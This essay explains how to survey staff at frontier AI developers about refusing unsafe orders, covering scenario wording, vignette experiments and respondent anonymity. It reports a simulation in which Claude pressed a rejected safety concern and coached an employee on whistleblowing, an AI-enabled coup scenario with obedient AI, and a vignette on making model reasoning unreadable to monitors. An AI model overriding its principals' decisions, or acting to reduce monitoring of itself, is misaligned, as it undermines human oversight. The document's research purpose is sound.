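# Would employees at AI developers refuse unsafe directives? How to measure it and what is known

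## Why staff cooperation matters, and why it is hard to measure

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), depend on their employees to turn decisions into working products. Suppose one company's leaders order the release of a new model that has just failed a safety test. The chief executive cannot carry out the order alone. Employees have to prepare the final version of the model, load it onto the servers that customers use, and write up the test results for the public, with or without the failure. The order is an unsafe directive for any of these employees who judges that the release creates a serious risk of harm. They can do the work, decline it, slow it down, or try to reverse the decision.

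The case is invented, but some employees at AI developers do have such doubts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe their employers can safely release the strongest models they have built. Some insiders expect a technical fix, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may hold back even if that hurts its own interests, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Because a reporter chose the sources, their accounts can establish that some employees are worried, but not what share of the staff is. Employees who worry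 about a release may also still be willing to work on it.

### What leaders need from their staff

Research scientists and engineers are the employees whose cooperation matters most. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist with more than a decade of AI investments argues that they hold more power than the executives who speak for them, mainly because they are scarce. Thousands of people could fill most posts at an ordinary technology company, but work on a frontier model can take doctoral-level training and experience of running tens or hundreds of thousands of chips together, which very few people have. One technologist told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though this was a guess and the essay acknowledges that the number has grown. The pay of standout researchers, $5 million a year or more, also suggests that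 they have power, since a company that spends so much to keep someone has a reason to listen when that person objects.

Staff also know things that nobody else does. The engineers who run a test are the first to learn that it failed, and they are the best placed to tell whether the failure was a fluke. Outsiders see far less, even when the company invites them in. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.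 Where no inspector has to approve a release, staff may be the only people able to object in time.

The check also depends on who controls the steps between the decision and the release. The Brookings essay acknowledges that perhaps no single employee can stop a model from going out, that leaders control the training budgets, and that when people resign in protest, others take their places, often with similar ideas. So the check works only if many people act together, or if the objectors include someone whose step nobody else can perform in time. Forty objectors in a department that the release doesn't need would be less able to stop the release than two who are the only people who know how to run the servers.

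### Automation and the need for consent

The claim that staff cooperation limits leaders is a special case of an older claim about rulers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the older claim while examining how a small group might use AI to seize a state. Even dictators rely on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out decisions, and a broad workforce to keep the economy going. All of these people can refuse to cooperate, which spreads power through a society. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a recent example from South Korea, where various commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, which probably prevented something worse.

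The argument continues that AI systems that outperform the best human experts could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and that their makers could build them to obey one person. A leader who had these systems would no longer need anyone's consent.

Davidson and his co-authors describe how this might happen inside an AI company. The company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management argues that these would harm productivity and gets its way. The system then carries out unethical but lawful instructions, and the people who might have refused no longer do the work. The opening case closely fits this scenario wherever no law forbids a developer from releasing a model that failed the developer's own test.

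The argument depends on two conditions: the AI must be able to do the work, and it must obey. According to the paper, the first required capabilities far beyond those of April 2025, when it was written. The paper also does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and a little evidence supports this. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a research scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, flagged the problem. A simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude kept raising it, helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up, and coached her on whistleblowing (disclosing a suspected danger to someone able to act on it).

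This simulation closely resembles the opening case, with an AI in place of the engineer, and is evidence against the assumption that automated staff would always comply. But it is a single simulation, and a company that disliked the result could train the next version differently. Whether automated staff would still act as a check on leaders would then depend on who decides how to train the system, and on whether the people training it would go along with a leader who wanted it to be obedient.

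In a footnote, the Forethought post on government deployment extends the argument from states to companies, noting that companies too have needed a large human bureaucracy, which limits the influence of whoever is at the top. It still treats government as a special problem because of its size and its monopoly on legitimate violence. That seems right, since a chief executive whose staff can no longer object still has to deal with courts, investors and competitors.

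### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic said in September 2026 that, by its own measure, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

METR's assessment comes closest to an outside check. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

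In informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure for themselves, estimating on average that AI made them around 12 times as productive. The two figures measure different things (a researcher can write code 12 times faster and still wait a week for a training run), but the gap between them is a reason to treat self-reports with care. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey on model use in May for its sample size, question granularity and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

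All of these numbers have a more basic shortcoming as measures of staff leverage, because they describe speed and share of work rather than how hard staff are to replace. Human researchers remain in control of the process at Anthropic. According to a summary by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A researcher who directs AI systems doing the work of ten people may be harder to replace than before, while the nine colleagues whose work the systems took over have lost their leverage. If so, the check that staff provide would depend on fewer people before it disappeared.

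The trend toward automation is less doubtful. METR saw signs that fully autonomous AI contributions will soon play a larger role. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely describes AI researchers as people working frantically to make themselves obsolete, who would be the first to lose their leverage if they succeed. Estimates of what staff would do therefore go out of date quickly.

### Whether staff judgement deserves the weight

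The case for relying on employees is that they are close to the technology, know which fixes might help, and can act faster than a legislature. The Brookings essay adds that employees have less ego at stake than their leaders and less incentive to maximise the company's stock price whatever the consequences.

Employees can still be wrong. A failed safety test may mean a dangerous model or a badly built test, and an engineer who sees one part of the system may not know what safeguards another team has added. The insiders who spoke to Mills disagree about whether the control problem is fixable, so some of them must be mistaken. Leaders may also be weighing concerns that seem remote to an engineer. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that executives worried that an agreement between companies to pause could cause antitrust trouble, and that Chinese competitors might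 pull ahead if American ones slowed down. An employee could take those concerns seriously and still refuse, but one who has never heard them is refusing with less information than the person giving the order.

The claim about incentives looks weaker than it did. In September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning stock market listings within a year, and Anthropic has since gone public. Employees with shares stand to gain from a successful release, as executives do, though on a smaller scale. Lovely recounts that in 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google, their parent company, because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. This doesn't prove that they stayed for the money, but leaders facing refusal can make the same sort of offer.

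Refusal can also change what a company does but have little effect outside it. After widespread opposition from its employees, Google did not renew a Pentagon contract called Project Maven in 2019, and Palantir took over the work. Similarly, if the engineers in the opening case are replaced and the model is released, their refusal has succeeded only if their aim was to take no part in the release rather than to prevent it.

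Finally, staff can use the same leverage against caution. Had the leadership in the opening case ordered its engineers to withhold a profitable model, those who thought the risk overblown, or who were counting on the share price, could have worked slowly or threatened to leave for a competitor. Staff pressure has already overturned a board's decision in a different kind of dispute, when OpenAI employees threatened in November 2023 to quit en masse unless the board brought back the chief executive it had fired. Whether a high readiness to resist is reassuring or alarming therefore depends on what staff would resist. A regulator deciding whether to require outside approval for releases would want to know that, and so would a board that assumes its engineers will speak up.

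### Three errors in the answers

The obvious way to find out whether employees would refuse unsafe directives is to ask them, but people do not always answer, and what they say may differ from what they think or would later do.

Social desirability bias is the error that occurs when people give the answer they expect others to approve of. At a frontier developer, the approved answer depends on who employees think will see it. Saying "I would refuse" sounds good among colleagues who pride themselves on caution, but it could seem disloyal on a form that might reach a manager. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) covers three safety staff who say that OpenAI dismissed them on pretexts and that the firings have had a chilling effect on former colleagues. OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Whichever account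 is right, employees who have read both may hesitate to say in a stranger's survey what they would refuse to do.

The intention–behaviour gap is the difference between what people say they would do and what they actually do. It can arise even when people answer honestly. An engineer imagining the failed safety test pictures a clear danger and a free choice. The real order might arrive late in the evening, with a plausible memo on why the test was flawed and a colleague already willing to do the job.

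Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. In a company, the error could run in either direction, because the most alarmed employees may be the most eager to answer or the most afraid to. The error can also be large. Suppose 40 of 100 engineers reply, and 30 of them say they would refuse to release the model. That is 75 per cent of those who replied, but the share of all 100 who would give that answer could be as low as 30 per cent, if none of the other 60 would, or as high as 90 per cent, if all of them would.

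## Defining the behaviour and writing the scenarios

Suppose all 100 engineers answered the survey question "Would you refuse an unsafe order?" and 75 said yes. The board still could not be sure what they had promised. Respondents have to accept that the order is unsafe, but at work that would be the hardest thing to decide, and colleagues would disagree about it. An engineer who has never judged any of the employer's decisions unsafe, and never will, can still honestly say yes. The question also mentions no consequences, so an engineer can say yes without picturing a lost bonus or an angry manager. And "refuse" could mean anything from complaining in a meeting to resigning.

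### Judging and acting

Because a directive is unsafe only for those who judge it so, the share of staff who resist one is a product of two quantities:

P(resists) = P(judges the directive unsafe) × P(resists, given that judgement)

Suppose 40 of 100 engineers think it is unsafe to release a model that failed a safety test, and half of those 40 would resist. The resistance rate is then 20%. Asking people only what they would do about an unsafe order would give 50%, which is 2.5 times the actual rate.

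The same mistake can rank two companies in the wrong order. For example, if 10 per cent of engineers at the first company judge a release unsafe and 90 per cent of those would resist it, then 9 per cent of all its engineers would resist. If 80 per cent at the second company judge the release unsafe and 30 per cent of those would resist it, the overall figure is 24 per cent. Answers to the general question would make engineers at the first company seem three times as likely to resist, when the share who would do so is less than half that at the second.

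Researchers also have to ask the same people both questions. Suppose they ask all 100 engineers, "If you judged this release unsafe, would you resist?" Of the 40 who do judge it unsafe, 20 say yes. Of the other 60, who are perhaps less inclined to object to anything, 18 say yes. Multiplying the overall 38 per cent who say yes by the 40 per cent who judge the release unsafe gives about 15 per cent, but the share who both judge it unsafe and say they would resist is 20 per cent.

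The formula leaves out people who oppose the release for some other reason, such as loyalty to a colleague who has refused. They may help to stop the release, so a survey should count them separately.

Splitting the quantity also shows where a check is weak. If few engineers judge the release unsafe, it may be because they never saw the test results. If many judge it unsafe but few would act, they may be afraid of losing their jobs. Leaders who want the release to go ahead can lower the first number with a memo saying the test was flawed, or the second with a warning about next year's bonuses.

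### A scale of responses

"Resists" needs a definition too. An engineer who receives the order has at least eight options.

| Response | What the engineer does |
|---|---|
| Comply | Prepares the release and keeps any doubts private |
| Comply with an objection | Prepares the release and tells the manager it is a mistake |
| Delay | Slows the work without openly declining it, for example by asking for another review or a written order |
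| Refuse | Openly declines to prepare this release and carries on with other work |
| Escalate inside | Takes the failed test to senior management, a safety committee or the board |
| Report outside | Takes the failed test to a regulator or a journalist |
| Resign | Leaves the company |
| Stop work together | Agrees with colleagues that none of them will work until the company withdraws the release |

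Reporting outside the company and collectively stopping work are forms of active resistance, meaning action to stop or reverse the decision. Whistleblowing can happen inside or outside the company, so it covers parts of two rows.

The rows can't be ranked on a single scale, because a response that requires a greater sacrifice from the employee doesn't always do more to stop the release. An employee who resigns gives up more than one who asks for a review, but a colleague can take over the work, while a review requested by the only engineer who can run the servers might delay the release for a week. People also combine responses, or try another when the first fails, so a survey should let them select several and ask which they would try first.

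Researchers should decide what counts as resistance before they see the answers. Suppose 100 engineers are asked how they would first respond to an unsafe directive, and 45 would comply, 20 would comply with an objection, 12 would delay, 8 would refuse, 9 would escalate internally, 1 would report externally, 2 would resign and 3 would join colleagues in stopping work. A researcher could use these answers to report 8 per cent resistance by counting only open refusal, 35 per cent by adding delay, escalation, external reporting, resignation and stopping work, or 55 per cent by also adding compliance with an objection.

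Each answer option should also describe a single act. "Resign or threaten to resign", a wording used in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, is double-barrelled because it joins two acts but allows only one answer. An employee who threatens to resign is bargaining and can back down, so someone who would never resign can truthfully choose this option. "Refuse or delay" has the same problem, as does "unsafe or unethical" in the description of an order.

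### Leaving and staying

Adam Fefer, a political scientist at the Horizons Project, a US pro-democracy organisation, sorts these responses differently. He developed his scheme for people who withdraw support from political leaders who abuse their power. *When Loyalties Shift*, which he co-wrote in Just Security, divides responses into "breaking" from an organisation (roughly, leaving) and "binding" within it (roughly, staying). It also divides them into speaking out, taking action (such as campaigning or demonstrating) and standing in the way by refusing to comply. Combining the two divisions gives six kinds of response, shown here with invented examples from an AI developer.

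| | Speaking | Acting | Standing in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Resigns and publishes the reasons | Resigns and campaigns for a law on releases | Resigns just before a step that nobody else can do |
| Staying | Records an objection in a meeting | Organises colleagues to petition the board | Refuses to prepare the release |

Some of Fefer's cases are clearly either leaving or staying. Employees of the US Social Security Administration resigned rather than hand over access to sensitive records, while members of the Ohio National Guard stayed and used encrypted group chats to discuss their doubts about deployments. Other cases involve both. When the chief executive of the software company Salesforce called for National Guard troops in San Francisco, staff criticised him and an investor resigned from the board of the company's charitable arm. The chief executive later apologised,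 but the case doesn't show whether the criticism or the resignation influenced him.

The grid helps a survey writer notice that "resign" alone is too vague, because an engineer who leaves quietly for a better-paid job and one who publishes the failed test on the way out would tick the same box. The survey should include a follow-up question on whether the person would give their reasons publicly. Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (2026) cautions that the successor of someone who resigns may be more sympathetic to the leader's agenda. It also describes loyalty as a spectrum from active loyalty to active disloyalty, along which people usually move in small steps and sometimes move back. On that view, a survey that covers only dramatic acts will miss most of these shifts.

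### Refusing one task or resigning

In September 2026, around the time the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, people on online forums argued at length about whether worried staff should leave or stay. One writer urged employees to stay, openly refuse harmful work, and let the company fire them if it was willing to. The writer expected managers to negotiate instead, because firing a respected colleague for a moral objection would lose them the trust of other staff and of investors. The writer also argued that staying keeps the job from someone with fewer scruples, and that others would take the refusal seriously because it is a daily burden.

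Critics answered that instead of firing an objector immediately, the company could move them to an unimportant job and wait for a mistake that made dismissal look reasonable. Someone who resigns can choose when to leave, and Coxon's departure had drawn newspaper coverage. Outsiders can easily check whether someone has resigned but not whether an employee is declining tasks, which makes staying easy to rationalise. Several participants also doubted that employees could tell which tasks were harmful.

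The defenders partly answered that last point by saying that refusing to work at all gives the employer an ordinary reason for dismissal, but refusing a particular task does so less obviously, if at all. The employee therefore has to be able to name the task. One participant recalled joining OpenAI already committed to doing no harmful work, but called this experience unusual because their manager was relaxed and they already had a reputation in the field.

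Much of this disagreement depends on how replaceable the objector is. A role is critical if the directive needs its holder's cooperation and the holder cannot be replaced in time. An engineer who refuses in a critical role stops the work even if the company sidelines them. In other roles the work continues, and sidelining the engineer costs the company only one salary. Researchers can find out which case applies by asking survey respondents who else could do the task and how long that person would need to learn it. They can also ask what respondents think the company would do if they refused, since both sides of the argument were mostly guessing about this.

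The closest thing to systematic evidence comes from politics. Pinckney (2025) and a co-author took a random sample of periods when democracies were eroding and collected data on resistance campaigns and the institutions that leaders depend on. Noncooperation by people inside those institutions was particularly successful, and activists were most effective at shifting insiders' loyalty when they used quiet diplomacy and built relationships. A forum participant drawing on the same research gave success rates of 67 per cent for noncooperation and 33 per cent for verbal protest, but warned that the sample was small and the data showed only a correlation.

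Another participant objected that opponents of a regime may face violence, but AI researchers do not. The reply was that the data covered elected governments, and that most of the insiders had risked their careers rather than their lives. That answers part of the objection, but people may be more willing to stop cooperating with a leader who is already losing. If so, noncooperation would look more effective than it is, and the leaders in the data would be a poor guide to a chief executive with a popular product and plenty of money.

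### Whether slow work is dishonest

A separate argument began earlier in 2026, after OpenAI agreed to work with the US military. A forum post said that OpenAI staff were obliged only to stop doing good work, not to resign. It said they could overlook bugs, approve code without reading it and spend their time on office politics.

Many readers who shared the writer's dislike of the company were appalled. They argued that an employee who takes a salary leads the employer and colleagues to expect an honest effort. Someone who secretly breaks that understanding when an employer seems bad enough gives everyone else reason to wonder when they will be next. An AI engineer who objects can leave without deceiving anyone, because other employers are hiring.

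Defenders replied that a contract exchanges particular work for pay and does not oblige anyone to share the chief executive's aims. They also said that OpenAI had broken its commitments first by abandoning the charitable purpose for which many people had joined. One critic conceded that this point was legitimate, but thought that anyone proposing sabotage should have to make such a case in detail rather than assume that readers agree.

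The two sides came closest to agreeing on working to rule, which means doing what the contract requires and nothing more. Some people who condemned sabotage would accept that, because it needs no lies. Asking for an order in writing also involves no deception. Ignoring a known fault while pretending to have checked for it is deception, and at an AI developer it could also make the product more dangerous. Another objection was strategic, that slowing one company might only help a less careful competitor. Others replied that if the leading companies all worked less well, everyone would have more time.

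Open and covert delay need separate answer options, whatever one concludes about the ethics. If an engineer asks for a review, managers learn that somebody is worried and can respond. If the engineer quietly works at half speed, managers learn only that the project is late. Covert delay is also the option respondents are least likely to admit to, since ticking it amounts to confessing to misconduct.

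### What wording changed in a survey of soldiers

US service members face a stricter version of the problem, because military law requires them to disobey unlawful orders and can punish them for disobeying lawful ones. In June 2025 Charli Carpenter, Geraldine Santoso and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty troops about this. According to *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (The Conversation, 2025), only 9 per cent said they would "obey any order", another 9 per cent did not know, and 2 per cent had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80 per cent understand their duty to disobey, which is the share left after subtracting those three groups.

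Far fewer respondents said they would disobey when the survey named a specific order. Between a third and a half were willing to disobey when the order was to torture prisoners, to attack a city with a nuclear weapon, or to shoot civilians or let them starve. The 80 per cent figure is therefore at least 30 percentage points too high for these orders.

Answers also varied with question order. When the item about bombing a city came first, 69 per cent of troops said they would obey, compared with 56 per cent when it followed questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. In another comparison, reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 points. Carpenter and Santoso call these results preliminary, and the 13-point drop measures the effect of question order only if troops were randomly assigned to the two versions.

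For a survey of AI staff, this suggests putting the scenarios before any questions about duty or ethics. An engineer who receives a real directive will probably not have just been thinking about when to disobey. If the company has recently had a public dispute about safety, though, answers given after the duty and ethics questions may be more realistic. If there are enough respondents, researchers can show half of them the scenarios first and the other half the questions first, then report both results.

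The same laboratory ran another survey that month with the polling company YouGov, asking 750 veterans and active-duty personnel and offering a third answer. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that 44 per cent would comply with an order to take part in a nuclear attack on a city, 42 per cent would refuse and 14 per cent chose "other". Many who chose "other" wrote that they would ask for clarification, protest up the chain of command, resign or go absent without leave. Some said that it would depend on whether the United States had been attacked first. A yes-or-no question would have made them choose between complying and refusing, and the refusal rate could have been anywhere from 42 to 56 per cent. The 44 per cent who would comply is lower than the 56 and 69 per cent in the other survey, but the two surveys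 differed in both respondents and answer options, so wording alone may not explain the gap.

None of these percentages carries over to AI developers. An engineer who refuses does not risk a court-martial, and usually can't point to a law that the order breaks. Military orders that are lawful but seem wrong are a closer match. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation* describes an anonymous survey that asked 221 senior officers, about 18 per cent of the students at three US war colleges, how they would likely respond to morally objectionable orders. Most held that officers should exercise moral discretion when needed. This too is agreement with a principle, and in the survey of 818 troops, many more people agreed with a principle than were willing to disobey a particular order.

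### A complete vignette

A vignette briefly describes a situation and asks respondents how they would react, which avoids the worst faults of the general question. The invented vignette below concerns a company's ability to monitor its own model. Many AI models write out their reasoning as text before they answer, and staff can read that text for signs of trouble. If a model does more of its reasoning in internal numbers, staff have less to read.

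> You are one of six engineers who prepare training runs for your company's next model. The current model writes out its reasoning, and a monitoring team reads samples of it. Your head of research wants to switch to a design that does most of its reasoning in a form people cannot read. The new design would cut training costs by a third. The monitoring team expects it would then catch about half as many cases of the model giving out customers' private data. Its members disagree about whether other checks would make up the difference. No law forbids the change. None of the other five engineers has objected. The last person who declined a project here moved to another team at the same pay. The head of research asks you to start converting the training code this week.

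The respondent then answers four questions.

1. Would carrying out this instruction create a serious risk of harm? (Yes / No / I would need to know more: please say what)
2. What would you do in the following week? Mark everything that applies.
   - Start the conversion and raise no objection
   - Start the conversion and tell the head of research that I object
   - Ask for a further review or a written instruction before starting
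   - Work on the conversion more slowly than I could, without saying so
   - Tell the head of research that I will not do the conversion, and continue with other work
   - Take the matter to senior management, a safety committee or the board
   - Report the matter to someone outside the company
   - Resign
   - Agree with colleagues to stop work until the company changes the decision
   - Something else (please describe)
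3. Which of these would you do first?
4. Suppose the head of research listens to your concerns and repeats the instruction. What would you do then? (Same options)

The text never describes the design as unsafe, so respondents must judge this themselves, and the first question records their judgement. That answer and the later ones supply both parts of the formula from the same people. The fourth question is included because asking for a review is an easy first step, and many who ask for one may comply once it is over.

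### Varying the vignette at random

A single vignette shows how people respond to one situation. To find out what affects their responses, researchers run a vignette experiment, in which they write several versions that differ in known ways and randomly assign them to respondents. Six features of the example are worth varying.

| Feature | Version printed above | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The model gives out private data | The model helps a user to make a biological weapon |
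| Certainty | The monitoring team disagrees about other checks | The team agrees that no other check would help |
| Legality | No law forbids the change | The company's lawyers believe that the change breaks the law |
| Who gives the order | The head of research | The chief executive |
| Personal cost | The last objector kept the same pay | The last objector lost a stock award |
| Colleagues | Nobody else has objected | Two of the other five have refused |

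Six features with two wordings each make 2⁶ = 64 versions. A computer picks one wording of each feature at random for every respondent. Few people will read any one version, but about half of all respondents will read each wording of a given feature, and random choice makes the two halves alike on average in everything else. The effect of a feature is the difference between the two halves' average answers.

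Suppose 200 engineers take part. Of the 100 who read that two colleagues have refused, 55 would resist, compared with 40 of the 100 who read that nobody has objected. The estimated effect of the colleagues' refusal is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate could vary by chance, is the square root of (0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100) + (0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100), or about 7 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 1 to 29 points. A survey of this size can detect an effect of 15 points but can estimate its size only roughly, and it would probably miss an effect of 5 points.

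Learning whether colleagues influence engineers more when an engineer has more to lose by refusing would be harder still. It requires comparing four groups of about 50, which doubles the standard error to roughly 14 percentage points. Giving each engineer several vignettes helps a little, but one person's answers resemble each other, and most engineers will have noticed what is changing by the third version.

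The scenarios include the colleagues feature because, as Waging Nonviolence argues, people decide whether to defect partly by what they expect others to do. Some hide their real views until someone else acts first. An engineer who would never object alone may still object as the third of six people to do so. If a survey doesn't describe the colleagues, each respondent has to imagine them.

It also matters who else takes a position. In *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, Oberfield (2026) found in an experiment that a pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made US service members more willing to disobey unlawful orders, while one from military leaders had no effect. Researchers could use the same method at an AI developer to compare the effect of a warning from the company's own safety team with that of a warning from a regulator.

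Researchers should first measure each feature's effect on the share of all respondents who resist, and only then on the share among those who judged the order unsafe. Suppose that in the version about private data, 30 of 100 engineers judge the change unsafe and 21 of them would resist. In the version about a biological weapon, 60 of 100 judge it unsafe and 36 of them would resist. Resistance rises from 21 to 36 engineers, but it falls from 70 to 60 per cent of those who judge the change unsafe, because the more alarming version adds people with weaker concern to that group. A researcher who looked only at the fall could wrongly conclude that greater danger made people less willing to act.

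Staff can also resist caution, so some respondents should read a reversed scenario in which the head of research tells the team to give up the cheaper design because nobody can monitor it. If 35 per cent would resist adopting the cheaper design and 33 per cent would resist giving it up, the survey has found a workforce that dislikes being overruled, and a board could not rely on staff as a check in favour of safety.

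## Reaching employees and protecting those who answer

A researcher has to choose who receives the questionnaire, who sends it, and how to check that the replies come from real employees. Collecting detailed information about respondents makes their answers more useful, because it shows which company or team would resist, but it also makes it easier for an employer to work out who said what.

### Whom to ask

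Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,500 do technical work and 30 hold critical roles in releasing a model. A survey of all 5,000 would help show whether a mass walkout was plausible. But most of them would never be ordered to release anything, so they risk little by promising to refuse. Surveying only technical staff gets closer to the people who would do the work, but it leaves out the lawyers who might have to approve the release and the writers who would describe a failed test to the public.

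The 30 people in critical roles matter most, but a random sample of 500 from the whole staff would include only about three of them. A researcher who can identify the 30 should invite all of them, plus a random sample of everyone else, and report the two groups separately. Outside researchers usually can't identify them and have to rely on respondents' descriptions of their own roles, and people may overestimate how hard they are to replace.

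Researchers must also decide who counts as staff. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) argues that legal protection should extend to contractors, unpaid advisers and interns. A survey has a similar reason to include contractors, because a company can order an outside tester, as well as an employee, to soften a report. It is harder to decide whether to include people who have recently left. They can no longer refuse the company's directives, but leaving them out removes some of those who objected most strongly.

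Even the number of employees at frontier developers is uncertain. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post by Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, who guessed that the 1,386 signatories of a petition asking the US government to pace AI development made up 8 to 10 per cent of them. That would put the total between about 13,900 and 17,300, so a survey with 300 answers would have reached roughly 2 per cent. The signatories would make a poor sample because they have all taken the same side on an issue close to the survey question.

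### Who runs the survey

The company has the only complete staff list. It can invite everyone, it knows what each person does, and it can give people working time to answer. But it would also hold the answers. OpenAI has had an anonymous reporting line since April 2024, and its post on its policy for raising concerns says that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations (OpenAI, 2026). An employee who hesitates to use that line would probably also hesitate to say in a company survey which orders they would refuse. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made a related criticism of an earlier version of the policy, that the legal team receiving complaints would also have to respond to them on the company's behalf. A company could also choose not to publish survey results it dislikes.

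An outside nonprofit can promise that the employer will never see the answers. But it has no staff list, and if it campaigns on the subject, employees who share its aims may be the most likely to reply. Companies can also make its work difficult. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports AI employees who raise concerns, told Transformer that one AI company had sent the nonprofit a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign on whistleblowing policies. He did not name the company.

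A university usually has less of a stake in the result, and its ethics board can review the questions and data handling before anyone answers. But a university also lacks a staff list, and ethics approval doesn't stop an employer from objecting. A university that receives money or computing time from a developer would also have to disclose that, or employees would have good reason to question its independence.

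Some outside researchers now work inside the companies. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, was to place a team of six inside the company for four months. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, under which it can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo could check a claim about a training run against other records, but nobody can independently establish what an engineer privately intends to do. If the same terms covered a survey of employees, OpenAI could probably block its findings by declining to attest to them, though Apollo could say publicly that OpenAI had declined.

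The best arrangement is probably for the company to give a university its staff list with job categories and tell employees in writing that they may take part. The university would send the invitations, keep the answers, and have a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds. If a developer refused, researchers would have to use weaker methods, and the refusal would be worth reporting.

### How the invitation arrives

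An invitation sent to work email addresses reaches nearly everyone, but the employer's systems may record who opened it and who followed the link. Researchers can reduce this risk by replacing the link with a short web address that employees can type into a personal device later. Some will forget, and those who remember may be the ones who care most about the subject.

Without a staff list, researchers have to approach people through professional networking sites, conferences or friends. This keeps the invitation off company systems, but it favours employees who are easy to find, such as researchers who publish under their own names, over those with no public profile, such as some engineers who maintain servers. Asking each respondent to pass the invitation to three colleagues reaches more employees, but respondents tend to choose colleagues who think as they do, and invitations that start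 in a safety team may never reach anyone outside it.

A public link is the cheapest way to survey employees, but its results are the hardest to interpret. If 300 people answer, the researcher can't calculate a response rate because nobody knows how many saw the link. One person can also answer several times. If the researcher instead sends invitations to a fixed list of 1,000 people, 300 answers are a 30 per cent response rate, and the researcher can at least work out how much the missing 70 per cent might change the result.

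Reminders raise response rates, but sending them only to people who haven't answered requires a record of who has. In an anonymous survey, reminders should therefore go to everyone who was invited.

### Confirming employment without a name

False respondents can badly distort a small survey. Suppose 20 engineers in critical roles answer and 6 of them (30 per cent) say they would refuse. If five outsiders pretend to be engineers and all say they would refuse, the figure rises to 11 out of 25, or 44 per cent. Activists might do this to make a company look divided, while the company's admirers might give false answers to lower the figure.

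The usual way to keep out impostors is to ask for a name and a work address, which is exactly what respondents want to withhold. Two organisations can divide the task instead:

1. The employee proves to the first organisation that he or she works at the company, for example by showing a staff badge on a video call.
2. The first organisation issues a random code that works once.
3. The employee enters the code on a website run by the second organisation and answers the questions there.

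The first organisation holds the names and the second holds the answers, so employees could be linked to their answers if the two compared records or a court ordered both to hand them over. A cryptographic method called a blind signature removes most of this danger. The employee's device creates the code and disguises it before the first organisation signs it. The signature is still valid after the device removes the disguise, but the first organisation has never seen the undisguised code and can't link it to a person.

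Timing can still give someone away. If one engineer proves her employment at 2.00 and one answer arrives at 2.05, it is easy to guess that the answer is hers. Keeping the survey open for several weeks and not storing exact times both help. The first organisation still has a list of people who asked to take part, so it should delete the names as soon as it has issued the codes. The method also takes more effort than a simple form, and some busy engineers who would have completed the form will give up.

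### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) chose weaker checks and less effort for respondents in its 2026 survey, which it developed with Coventry University in England. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta could take part. The survey has a five-minute core part and a ten-minute extended part. Both parts and all their questions are optional, and respondents don't have to name their employer. The university's ethics board approved the structure and the questions.

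AIWI says it does not record IP addresses or use cookies, and that it stores any contact details separately from the answers. It asks people on a work device or an insecure network to switch, and provides a code they can scan with a personal phone. Anyone who would rather talk can book an encrypted video interview under an email alias.

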